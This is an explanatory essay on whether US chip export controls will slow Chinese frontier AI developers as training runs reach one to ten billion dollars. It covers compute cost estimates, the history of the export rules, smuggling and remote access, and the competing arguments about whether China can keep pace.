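# Would a compute disadvantage slow China's frontier AI models once training runs cost billions of dollars?

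## What a billion-dollar training run is, and what the chip controls restrict

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of advanced chips used to develop artificial intelligence (AI), including the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most of these chips come from the American company Nvidia. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba therefore have fewer and weaker chips than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, yet their best models have stayed within months of the American ones. Some analysts expect that to change once the computing for a single model costs one to ten billion dollars. Others think Chinese developers can keep up by using more efficient algorithms, imitating American models, and obtaining chips through smuggling, renting abroad or buying from domestic makers.

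### Training compute and scaling laws

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which a computer adjusts step by step until the model predicts text well. Developers call this computation a training run. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 3.8e25 FLOP, or 38 followed by 24 zeros, which matches the figure listed by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the computing behind AI models.

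Developers keep enlarging their runs because of an empirical regularity. When researchers train a series of ever larger language models, the error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve. In a simple form the curve is

L = E + k · C^(−a)

where L is the error, C the training compute, E the part of the error that no amount of training removes, and k and a are constants fitted to the experiments. Because a is small, progress is expensive: each tenfold increase in compute removes the same modest fraction of whatever avoidable error is left. For the discovery of these scaling laws Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, credit Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022).

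A scaling law describes how average prediction error falls with scale under a given method. Developers can't use it to predict which skills will appear at which size, and a better method lowers that error at every scale. Still, Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that increases in scale accounted for about two thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade.

In the same analysis, the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024 (90% interval 3.7 to 4.6). For frontier models, defined there as the ten largest at the time of release, the rate was 5.3-fold over the whole period and about 4.2-fold after 2018. Epoch AI recommends summarizing the growth as four to five times a year. Growth at that rate from the 3e23 FLOP used to train OpenAI's GPT-3, released in May 2020, gives 1e25 to 3e25 FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 appeared with about 2e25.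 In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of frontier language models had grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, with an interval of four to six.

The growth in training compute has had at least one conspicuous exception. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, on less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes this to commercial pressure. OpenAI was getting large gains from post-training, the refinement that follows the main run, and did not take the time to scale up post-training. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship to return to larger runs.

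Epoch AI attributes about 40% of the growth since 2018 to larger numbers of chips and about a third to longer runs. Runs cannot lengthen forever, because a model that takes too long to train is out of date when it is finished. If runs stop lengthening around 2027, developers who want to stay on the trend will have to add chips faster than before, which would be harder in a country short of chips.

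### From dollars to chips

How many chips a sum of money represents depends on the rent for an hour of chip time, the chip's speed on paper, and the share of that speed a run achieves. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, connect them in one formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Its peak is 9.89e14 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Real runs fall well short of the peak because chips wait for data and for one another. At 40% utilisation, an H100 completes about 1.4e18 FLOP in an hour. At a rent of $2 an hour, $1 billion pays for 500 million chip-hours, or about 7e26 FLOP. A run of that size needs about 208,000 H100s to finish in 100 days,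 and a $10 billion run of the same length needs about 2.1 million.

These assumptions are round numbers, and changing them changes the result considerably. Denain and Wu applied the formula to the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with rents of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and utilisation of 15% to 35% for ordinary training. $1 billion buys 1.8e26 FLOP at the highest rent and lowest utilisation, and 8.3e26 at the lowest rent and highest utilisation. They assume even lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, in which developers score a model's attempts at tasks and adjust the model accordingly, because generating the attempts uses the chips less efficiently.

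The $2 rent is also out of date. H100s rented for just under $2 an hour at the start of 2026 and for nearly $3 by August, according to Silicon Data figures in a Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported in October that a second series, from Ornn Data, showed a smaller rise of 35% since January. At $3 an hour, $1 billion buys 4.7e26 FLOP, or 139,000 H100s for 100 days. A run that cost $1 billion in January would have cost almost half as much again in August for the same computation, so FLOP and chip counts are steadier measures of a run's size than dollars.

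Since developers now use many kinds of chip, analysts convert mixed fleets into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast on that measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The unit doesn't account for memory, the links between chips or the available software, which also affect how much work a cluster gets through. The H800, for example, counts as one full H100e, but Denain and Wu assumed lower utilisation for it than they normally would because its memory and links are slower.

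### Renting a run and buying a cluster

"Billion-dollar scale" can refer to the cost of a training run or the cost of the machines, and the two differ by about a factor of ten. A run occupies a cluster for a few months, after which the owner can use the chips for something else. Cottier and colleagues therefore charge a run only for the value the hardware loses during the run. On this basis, GPT-4 cost $40 million, while the hardware OpenAI used cost about $800 million to acquire.

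An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025, Epoch AI estimates, so the 208,000 needed for a $1 billion run would cost $5.4 billion, excluding servers, networks and buildings. The largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. Capital costs for the complete site are $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100 equivalent. At that price, the cluster for a $1 billion run costs about $10 billion, and the cluster for a $10 billion run about $100 billion. Hardware loses about 9% of its value in 100 days at the depreciation rate that Cottier and colleagues use, and 9% of $10 billion is close to the $1 billion that the rental formula gave.

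A company that spends $1 billion on a complete cluster gets about 20,000 H100e, enough for a training run costing roughly $100 million over 100 days. A company with a large computing budget may also spend only a small part of it on final training runs. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that about $500 million of this went to final training runs for released models, including GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments, generated data and unreleased models.

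### Where known models stand

The table applies the conversion to two known models and to both ends of the disputed range. The last column gives the cost of a whole site, calculated at $50,000 per H100e.

| Run | Chip-hours | Rent at $2 an hour | Training compute (FLOP) | Chips needed for 100 days | Cost of a site that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.788 million | $5.6 million | about 4e24 | 1,200 | $58 million |
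| Grok 4 | 246 million | $490 million | about 5e26 | 103,000 | $5 billion |
| A $1 billion run | 500 million | $1 billion | 7e26 | 208,000 | $10 billion |
| A $10 billion run | 5 billion | $10 billion | 7e27 | 2.1 million | $100 billion |

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and reported that the final training run alone used 2.788 million H800-hours. A billion-dollar run would take about 180 times as many. DeepSeek's success with V3 is therefore evidence of what a skilled team can do at less than a hundredth of that scale.

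Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, comes much closer. Epoch AI estimated its 246 million H100-hours from xAI's statements about this model and its predecessor, and warns that those statements were often vague. Epoch also estimated that the run took 5e26 FLOP, which implies utilisation of about 57% in 16-bit arithmetic, a high figure. At 40%, the same run would have cost about $700 million, still somewhat short of a billion. xAI trained Grok 4 on Colossus, its supercomputer in Memphis, which had an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion and drew about 300 megawatts in March 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The hardware cost is about fourteen times the estimated cost of the run.

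Public estimates don't cover the closed models that American companies released in 2026. Epoch AI's list of runs above 1e25 FLOP ends in mid-2025, and in September 2026 Epoch AI still gave Grok 4 as the largest known run. Whether any run has cost $1 billion can therefore only be inferred. OpenAI certainly had enough computing power for one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company had the use of about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 (90% interval 1.25 to 2.2 million), after roughly quadrupling its computing power in each of the two preceding years. A $1 billion run would have used an eighth of that capacity for 100 days, and a $10 billion run over the same period would have needed more than all of it.

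Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of frontier runs had also risen, by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9). Costs rose more slowly than compute largely because chips improved. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million, Cottier and colleagues projected a billion-dollar run by the start of 2027. If costs grow at the same rate from Grok 4's $490 million, they pass $1 billion in the spring of 2026 and $10 billion around the end of 2028. These dates have a wide margin of error, because GPT-5 departed from the trend in compute. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, expected billion-dollar runs too early. He said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year and up to ten billion within the next two, but the largest known run of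 2025 cost about half a billion.

### What the controls restrict

The American rules limit the chips that a Chinese company can lawfully get, not the size of the model it may train. These limits can act as a proportional penalty or a fixed ceiling. A proportional penalty raises the cost of compute by a constant percentage, for instance because the permitted chips are slower for their price, and a company with enough money can pay it. A fixed ceiling caps the number of chips a company can get, however much it is willing to pay. Much of the disagreement about billion-dollar runs is about whether China faces a penalty or a ceiling, because a ceiling that allows a $100 million run may rule out a $10 billion one.

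The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that administers export controls, released the first rule on 7 October 2022, and it took effect in stages over the next two weeks. It covered advanced chips, items for supercomputers in China, and equipment and American expertise for advanced Chinese chip factories (Mondaq, *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China*, 2022). A chip needed a licence if it exceeded thresholds for both computing performance and interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's arithmetic speed but had slower links. DeepSeek could therefore train V3 on chips that complied with the rule when Nvidia launched them.

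BIS closed that opening a year later with a rule issued in October 2023 and in force from 17 November, which dropped the interconnect test. A chip now needed a licence if it exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new one for performance density, which BIS added to stop buyers from assembling many small chips into the equivalent of a restricted one. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) adds that licence applications for China would face a presumption of denial, and that the rule also applied abroad to any firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The rule did not expressly mention renting, so Chinese companies could apparently still lease time on advanced chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes the growth of this practice in Southeast Asia.

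Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was much slower at arithmetic, and it shows how large a proportional penalty can be. According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on H20s in early 2025 bought about a third as much performance as a dollar spent on H100s, and less than a fifth as much as a dollar an American buyer spent on Nvidia's newer GB200.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and set caps for many countries (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025). The Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In April 2025 it tightened the rules for China by telling Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence, but in July it said it would grant the licences.

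Epoch AI estimates that H20 sales fell from $4.4 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.9 billion in the second and $0.2 billion in the third, and it records none for the fourth. The American licence requirement explains the first part of that fall, but it cannot explain all of the rest, because by late summer Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

The same thing happened with a better chip, the H200. President Trump had refused to let China have the B30A, a chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, according to the American think tank IFP. In December 2025 he said that he would allow sales of the H200, and in January 2026 BIS began to consider licences for it case by case. The H200 matches the H100 in peak speed and has more memory, so each one counts as a full H100e. It is still a generation behind Nvidia's GB300, which delivered about 2.3 times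 as much performance per dollar at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. China, which wants its companies to buy domestic chips, then blocked imports of the H200. Part of its chip shortage in 2026 was therefore its own choice, which makes the evidence from that year harder to interpret.

The most recent measure, a rule BIS released on 16 November 2026, deals with Chinese companies renting remote access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. It also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule is scheduled to take effect on 19 November, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

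## The case that the controls bite harder as training runs grow

A developer with 50,000 of Nvidia's H800 chips could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in under three days but would need more than eleven years for a $10 billion run. Some analysts therefore expect the controls to slow Chinese developers more as runs grow.

Amodei made the best-known version of the argument in January 2025, writing in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that cheap Chinese models had made the controls more important. A week earlier, DeepSeek had released R1, a version of V3 with extra training in step-by-step reasoning. Nvidia's shares had fallen by about 17%, and it seemed possible that such models had made the controls pointless.

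Amodei has a stake in the question, because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and benefits from rules that hold them back. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a $30 trillion market. According to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026), supporters of freely downloadable models also blame Anthropic for pushing the Trump administration towards a stance that favours closed ones. But Anthropic also has a financial reason not to oppose Nvidia's chip sales. According to Storyboard18's *Anthropic CEO criticises Nvidia and US administration at Davos*, Nvidia had announced that it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Two months after that announcement, Amodei told Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) that selling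 Nvidia's H200 chips to China was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Analysts who sell no models have reached conclusions similar to his, and the premises can be checked without relying on his word.

### Why better methods do not reduce the demand for chips

The first of three dynamics Amodei describes is the scaling law. In his illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%.

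The second is that researchers keep finding methods that deliver the same result for less compute. Suppose one of them halves the cost, so a company that used to solve 60% of the tasks for $100 million could now do so for $50 million. Amodei expects the company to keep spending $100 million, because a more capable model is worth so much, and to get what $200 million would have bought before, which is about 66% on his illustrative curve. A rival with $10 million that learns the same method moves from 40% to 46%, so the gap is still 20 points. A better method narrows the gap only while the leader lacks it, and Amodei expected American companies to adopt DeepSeek's improvements quickly.

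Spending has followed this pattern so far: frontier runs became more expensive even as methods improved, with GPT-5 as a partial exception.

Amodei also used the second dynamic to argue that V3 was in line with the trend. He guessed that better methods cut the cost of a given capability about fourfold a year. V3 came close to American models that were up to a year old, and he put it a factor of two behind them on the scaling curve, so he thought a cost about eight times lower would have been normal. That conclusion depends heavily on his guess. His team's published estimate from 2020 was 1.68-fold a year, which would make the normal saving a little over threefold. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train and V3's final run cost less than $6 million, so at the slower rate V3 looks more like a real advance on the trend.

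The third dynamic is that developers sometimes find something new to scale. In 2024 it was reinforcement learning for reasoning, the second stage of training that turned V3 into R1. Spending on this stage was still so small that raising it from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, and several companies could afford that. Amodei called this period a "crossover point" and predicted that it would soon end, as the leaders raised their spending on the second stage to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

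### How large a diversion can stay hidden

SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip industry, had reported that DeepSeek owned about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. Amodei estimated that these chips cost roughly $1 billion and that their number was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had. He argued that DeepSeek was therefore not much shorter of chips than its rivals, and that its success did not show that the controls had failed.

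Epoch AI's estimates suggest that DeepSeek's disadvantage was larger. They imply that OpenAI could use more than 400,000 H100e at the end of 2024, eight times DeepSeek's reported total even if every DeepSeek chip counts as a full H100. If that is right, DeepSeek came close to the frontier despite a much larger compute disadvantage than Amodei supposed, which weakens his use of the case. The case is still weak evidence about larger runs, because V3 used only a small part of DeepSeek's compute.

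On smuggling, Amodei wrote that the controls were never meant to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. He argued that someone can hide $1 billion of trade, but "it's hard to hide $100B or even $10B", and that a million chips may be difficult to smuggle physically. At $26,000 per H100, $1 billion buys about 38,000 chips, $10 billion about 385,000 and $100 billion about 3.8 million. With 385,000 chips, a developer could complete a $1.8 billion run in 100 days. So even if smugglers got $10 billion of chips into China, those chips would support a run at the lower end of the disputed range, but not a $10 billion run.

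Two later cases test the claim. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. In *No Red Flags*, published by SemiAnalysis in December 2026, Nanos, Patel and Sherman found at least $11 billion of suspicious server trade in the public statistics for that year alone. They infer from the high average price that many of the servers held AI chips, though the trade category also includes ordinary servers.

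If they are right, Amodei's claim holds only in a narrow sense. The trade was too large to hide, since analysts could find it in published figures, but it went ahead anyway. Larger diversions are easier to detect, but detection limits China's supply only if a government acts on it. Clark (2025), testifying to the House of Representatives for Anthropic, had similarly said that the controls would work only if the government closed loopholes, including those in enforcement.

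### Where a patchwork supply runs out

In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Barath Harithas, then a senior fellow there, estimates that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of that year and China 4.6 million. He does not think these totals are decisive. His rough threshold is whether China can bring together enough chips for at least one developer to match the largest American training runs.

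Harithas thinks China can keep up in the near term by combining smuggled chips, the weaker models that Nvidia made for China, and domestic chips. He says this supply could already match a cluster of 100,000 chips, the size of xAI's in Memphis, and could possibly keep pace as American clusters grew to 300,000, 500,000 or even a million. But if current trends continue, a single frontier model will need millions of chips by 2030, and he expects a "scrappy patchwork approach" to fail then. He sees the purpose of the controls as raising the minimum scale needed to compete beyond what such a supply can support, which doesn't require stopping every chip.

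If all the chips were as good as H100s, 100,000 of them could in 100 days complete a training run costing about $480 million. In the same time, 300,000 to 500,000 could complete one costing $1.4 billion to $2.4 billion, and a million could complete one costing $4.8 billion. By Harithas's argument, then, Chinese developers would start to fall behind when a run costs somewhere between about $5 billion and $10 billion, or more, rather than as soon as it costs $1 billion.

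Harithas's count of Chinese chips may be too generous, which would bring the limit closer. It includes 1.9 million H20s and similar chips, which are slow at training, and 1.9 million chips from Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, for 2024 and 2025 together. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cite reports that Huawei made 200,000 of its main AI chip in 2024 and aimed for 400,000 in 2025. Harithas also assumes that Beijing will concentrate chips among a few developers, whereas Blablová and Rahman describe a supply scattered among dozens. But his count leaves out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

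### A ceiling or a higher price

The argument holds only if frontier runs keep growing and the controls act as a fixed ceiling rather than a proportional penalty. The table shows why the second condition matters by comparing a ceiling of 500,000 H100s with a penalty that triples the cost of compute, as the H20 roughly did. The compute ratio is the leader's training compute divided by the follower's, assuming the follower puts all its chips into one run of the same length.

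| Cost of the leader's run | H100s needed for 100 days | Compute ratio under the ceiling | Cost of matching the run under the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 21,000 | 1 | $300 million |
| $1 billion | 208,000 | 1 | $3 billion |
| $10 billion | 2.1 million | 4.2 | $30 billion |

The ceiling has no effect on the two smaller runs but limits the follower to less than a quarter of the leader's compute on the largest. If the leader's compute then grew fivefold in a year and the ceiling stayed the same, the leader would have more than 20 times the follower's compute. In practice the follower's supply also grows, so the argument holds only if Chinese supply grows more slowly than frontier runs. The follower could also halve the ratio by training for twice as long, but that would be a one-time reduction.

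The penalty limits the size of Chinese training runs only if the money to pay for them runs out. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) argues that Chinese developers lack the revenue and capital to compete, as well as the chips. That is plausible for a company facing a $30 billion bill, but less clear for the Chinese government, which, according to the same paper, has already spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and semiconductors.

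Blablová and Rahman, writing for Epoch AI, often describe obstacles that are closer to a penalty on training than a ceiling on its scale. They conclude that China will have a "substantial disadvantage in AI scaling for at least the rest of the decade", unless the controls erode or Beijing solves several technical problems in record time. Most of their reasons are problems that make training more expensive or difficult. Chinese factories have to discard more than half of their advanced chips as defective, and the software for Huawei's chips is unreliable. They say explicitly that these problems don't stop Chinese developers from training frontier models. They also find the domestic chip supply too small and too scattered for the largest runs, but this would be a ceiling only if foreign chips were unavailable too. Their article therefore supports a lasting disadvantage more firmly than one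 that suddenly grows at a certain scale.

### Amodei's forecast and events up to late 2026

Amodei predicted that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He said several American companies would certainly have the chips by then. If China could not get millions of chips too, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time.

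By the middle of 2026 the predicted date was a little later. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI of this kind was likely if the scaling laws held for "a year or two longer", which means 2027 or 2028. He was broadly right about American chips, since OpenAI alone had well over a million H100e by the end of 2025. But no publicly known training run has used close to a million chips, and the largest, Grok 4, was of a size Harithas thought China could already match. Unless American companies trained much larger models in 2026 without disclosing it, frontier runs have not yet reached the scale at which, on this argument, the controls would have a large effect.

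Amodei expected the period in which several companies could produce good reasoning models to end rapidly, so the change should be visible by now. Yet in July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked above most models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models*. In January 2025 Amodei had described DeepSeek's V3 as close to American models seven to ten months older, and in May 2026 Anthropic said only that the American lead was "at least several months". These rough estimates give no sign that the lead had grown.

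Anthropic now explains this differently from how Amodei did in 2025, when he credited DeepSeek's engineers and its sizeable stock of chips and took no position on whether it had copied American models. In the 2026 paper, Anthropic still praises Chinese talent but says that developers stayed close by smuggling chips, using data centres abroad and training on the outputs of American models (known as distillation).

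If Chinese developers could use restricted chips abroad, they never reached the ceiling, so their success does not refute the claim that a ceiling would slow them. But that access would mean that one of the argument's two conditions has not held in practice. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026), a former official who favors stricter controls, told senators that the government had known about remote access for years without dealing with it. Distillation poses a different problem for the argument, because a developer that learns from a stronger model gets some of the benefit of a large run without the chips for it.

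Feith sees the smuggling as evidence that the controls work, along with complaints from leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek that they cannot get enough advanced chips. The complaints are somewhat credible because these companies have little reason to advertise a weakness to investors, though they may hope to persuade Washington to relax the rules. The complaints show that chips are scarce, but not how much better the companies' models would have been with more of them.

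In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly. Amodei also asked Washington to withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to act against smuggling and remote access (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Tighter controls would reduce China's supply of compute, but if American companies slowed down by training smaller models, frontier runs would take longer to outgrow that supply.

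Anthropic thinks the American lead could reach 12 to 24 months by 2028 if governments close off both illicit computing power and distillation. With that lead, China would not match the best models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030.

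## The case that China can keep pace with less compute

The modest version of the opposing view is that a determined country can gather enough chips for at least one leading developer to train models at today's scale, and can use better methods to get more out of those chips. The strong version is that this will remain true however large training runs become.

Even some people who expect the controls to work, such as Harithas, accept the modest version, so the dispute is mainly about larger runs.

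### Who holds the view

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has described China as "right behind us". The claim helps Nvidia, because if Chinese developers will keep up anyway, Washington gains little by stopping the company from selling to them. Huang has said Chinese demand for Nvidia's H200 chip is high. But in January 2026 Mint reported that people at Chinese technology companies no longer considered the chip good enough for training the best models.

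Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told a House committee in April 2026 that a shortage of chips and capital had forced Chinese developers to make efficiency central to their research (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). Many of their models, for example, use only some of their parameters for each token or store numbers less precisely. Chan said that smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad and distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, had also helped. He concluded that US export controls on chips slow China in the near term but are unlikely to halt its progress in the long run.

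That is a weaker claim than saying China can keep pace, since a country can keep progressing while falling behind. Chan himself said that the United States would have a decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and a race to human-level AI. He thinks Beijing cares more about using AI in factories, hospitals and public services. If he is right, a lag may matter less to China, but that doesn't give us a reason to expect the lag to be shorter.

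Tang Jie is a Tsinghua University professor who founded the Chinese developer Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai. In January 2026 he told a conference in Beijing that open models made Chinese developers feel good but that the gap with the United States "might still be widening", according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Mint quoted the remark in an article about China's chip shortage, but the reason Tang gave, in ChinaTalk's translation, was that most American models are closed. He seems to have meant that comparing only freely downloadable models overstates how well China is doing.

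By June Tang sounded more confident. Just after Zhipu released its GLM-5.2 model, an X user asked when China would match Fable 5, then the strongest model Anthropic had opened to the public. An independent researcher guessed seven months and Elon Musk guessed the first quarter of 2027, according to 财联社's *中国大模型何时能达Fable级别？* (2026). Tang replied that it "won't take that long", according to Hindustan Times' *The Brains Who Powered China’s Surprising AI Leap*.

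Tang had a financial reason to sound optimistic both times, so his warning is better evidence than his forecast. Zhipu sold shares to the public in January, the month of his speech, and was promoting a new model in June.

The two statements are also compatible, because a Chinese developer could match Fable 5 while Anthropic moved on to something better. If each American model takes longer to match than the one before, the gap is widening even though China eventually matches them all. Musk added that Chinese developers would find it easier to match benchmark scores than real usefulness. In August, Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 had matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cybersecurity, but this was the company's own claim and covered only one field.

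### Arguments that depend on the present scale

As Harithas argues, the number of chips one developer can use at once matters more than the national total. If each of the 4.6 million AI chips he counted in China did a quarter of the work of an H100, a $1 billion run would need about a fifth of them for 100 days. China could therefore make up for a large national disadvantage by concentrating its chips with one developer. A $10 billion run of the same length would need almost twice as many chips as the whole country had.

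Money sets a similar limit. Mint cites a UBS estimate that China's leading internet companies together spent about $57 billion on capital investment in 2025, roughly a tenth as much as their American peers. At the American price of $50,000 per H100e, that would pay for five clusters big enough for a $1 billion run, but only a little over half of one for a $10 billion run. Beijing could pool several years of spending, though not all of that spending goes to AI.

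Concentrating chips on one training run also takes them away from other uses. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told the January conference that meeting delivery commitments already took up most of his company's compute. A company like Alibaba would have to serve fewer customers to assemble a much larger cluster for one run, or the government would have to take chips from the company's rivals.

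Another argument is that controls on hardware are always a step behind. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, examined Hunyuan-Large, a language model that Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent stated that it had used H20s, which Nvidia could then legally sell to China. Gupta and his co-authors looked for traces of the hardware in the training code:

- The code uses an Nvidia communication library, which rules out chips from its competitor AMD.
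- It uses a 16-bit number format that Nvidia has supported only since its Ampere generation.
- It lets chips read one another's memory directly, a feature that Nvidia reserves for data-centre chips.

These traces are consistent with the H20, but also with the restricted A100 and H100, so the main evidence that Tencent used permitted chips is still the company's own statement.

Tencent made up for slow chips with methods that were already widely known. It used a design that activates only part of the model at a time, lower-precision arithmetic, and Microsoft software that splits a model across many chips. The H20 also has more memory than the common version of the H100 (96 gigabytes versus 80), which helps with large models.

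Gupta and colleagues expect the pattern to repeat. Whenever Washington sets a performance threshold, Nvidia has a financial incentive to design a chip just below it, and better software then makes that chip more useful than the threshold implies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the controls work only if someone can check who uses a chip after its sale and stop developers from pooling weaker chips, and that the rules provide no way to do either.

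*Whack-a-Chip* doesn't show that export controls are futile for large runs. Tencent's model did well against other open models, but the largest of those, Llama 3.1-405B, took about an eighteenth of the compute of a $1 billion run. The paper also puts the H20 at three quarters of the H100's performance, which looks far too high. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on H20s bought about a third as much performance as a dollar spent on H100s, so the paper's figure could be right only if an H20 cost more than twice as much as an H100.

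Those who think China can keep pace have a stronger argument about timing. The US government took a year to close the loophole that allowed H800 sales to China, and four years to issue a rule on renting chips abroad. Delays like these leave time for a $1 billion training run, but for a $10 billion run, a loophole would have to supply the equivalent of about two million H100s before the government closed it.

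### Arguments that could hold for larger runs

A follower can use less compute because it knows which approaches work. Only about a tenth of OpenAI's development compute in 2024 went to final runs for released models, so a rival that can skip the failed approaches saves part of the rest. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025) notes that DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model four months after OpenAI introduced o1, the first model of that kind. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who now works at Tencent, told the January conference that once someone has shown an approach to work, Chinese teams can usually reproduce it within months, using very few chips.

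This advantage should persist when training runs cost $10 billion, because mistakes become more expensive as runs grow. But a developer that knows a run will succeed still needs just as much compute for it, and American developers can make their methods harder to copy by keeping them secret.

It is also mainly a way to follow the leading labs. Yao thought that China still had too few people willing to take risks on unproven ideas. Lin, who said that American compute might be ten to a hundred times China's, gave a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years, and called even that very optimistic.

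Finding new methods takes compute too. Hampton (2025), in *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?*, describes a Chinese laboratory that was developing techniques similar to those behind OpenAI's video generator Sora in 2024. The laboratory lacked the computing power to apply them to clips longer than a few seconds.

The controls also give China a stronger motive to make its own chips. Beijing set out to lead the world in semiconductors as early as 2014, but Chan says American restrictions greatly sped up this effort. Before 2023 Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips, and by 2025 Chinese makers had 41%. Part of their gain in share came from the loss of Nvidia's chips, so it doesn't show that China has more computing power than it would have had without the controls.

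Slow rule-making also helped Chinese chipmakers. The United States restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, in December 2024, but the press had reported the plans six months earlier. Goujon and colleagues say this gave Huawei ample time to stockpile the memory, though they expected the stockpile to help only for a while.

Domestic chip production could in principle support training runs of any size, so this argument also applies to runs larger than today's. But it requires Chinese factories to make millions of competitive chips while American runs are still growing. Yao, who thought China's chances of taking the lead were quite high, said one condition was a breakthrough in lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips.

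### What diminishing returns imply

The most general support for the strong version comes from the scaling law itself. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a leader whose training budget grows every year with a "meek" follower who always spends $1,000. They start level. Each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation and algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient, and both developers get the full benefit. The leader also increases its spending about 3.6-fold a year. The error follows the scaling law, with values fitted to earlier experiments:

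L = 1.7 + 1070 · C^(−0.155)

where C is effective compute. On this curve, with methods held fixed, going from a $10 million run to a $100 million run lowers the error by 0.045. Going from $1 billion to $10 billion lowers it by 0.022, about half as much. After t years, the gap between the two developers is

ΔL = 1070 · [(3.92^t · C₀)^(−0.155) − (14^t · C₀)^(−0.155)]

where C₀ is the 1e20 FLOP that $1,000 buys at the start, 3.92 is the combined yearly gain from chips and algorithms, and 14 also includes the growth in the leader's spending. The table gives the results, together with the lag that follows from the same growth rates.

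| Years since the start | Compute ratio (training) | Gap in error | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.12 | 6 months |
| 3 | 46 | 0.20 | 17 months |
| 5 | 580 | 0.18 | 29 months |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.09 | 58 months |

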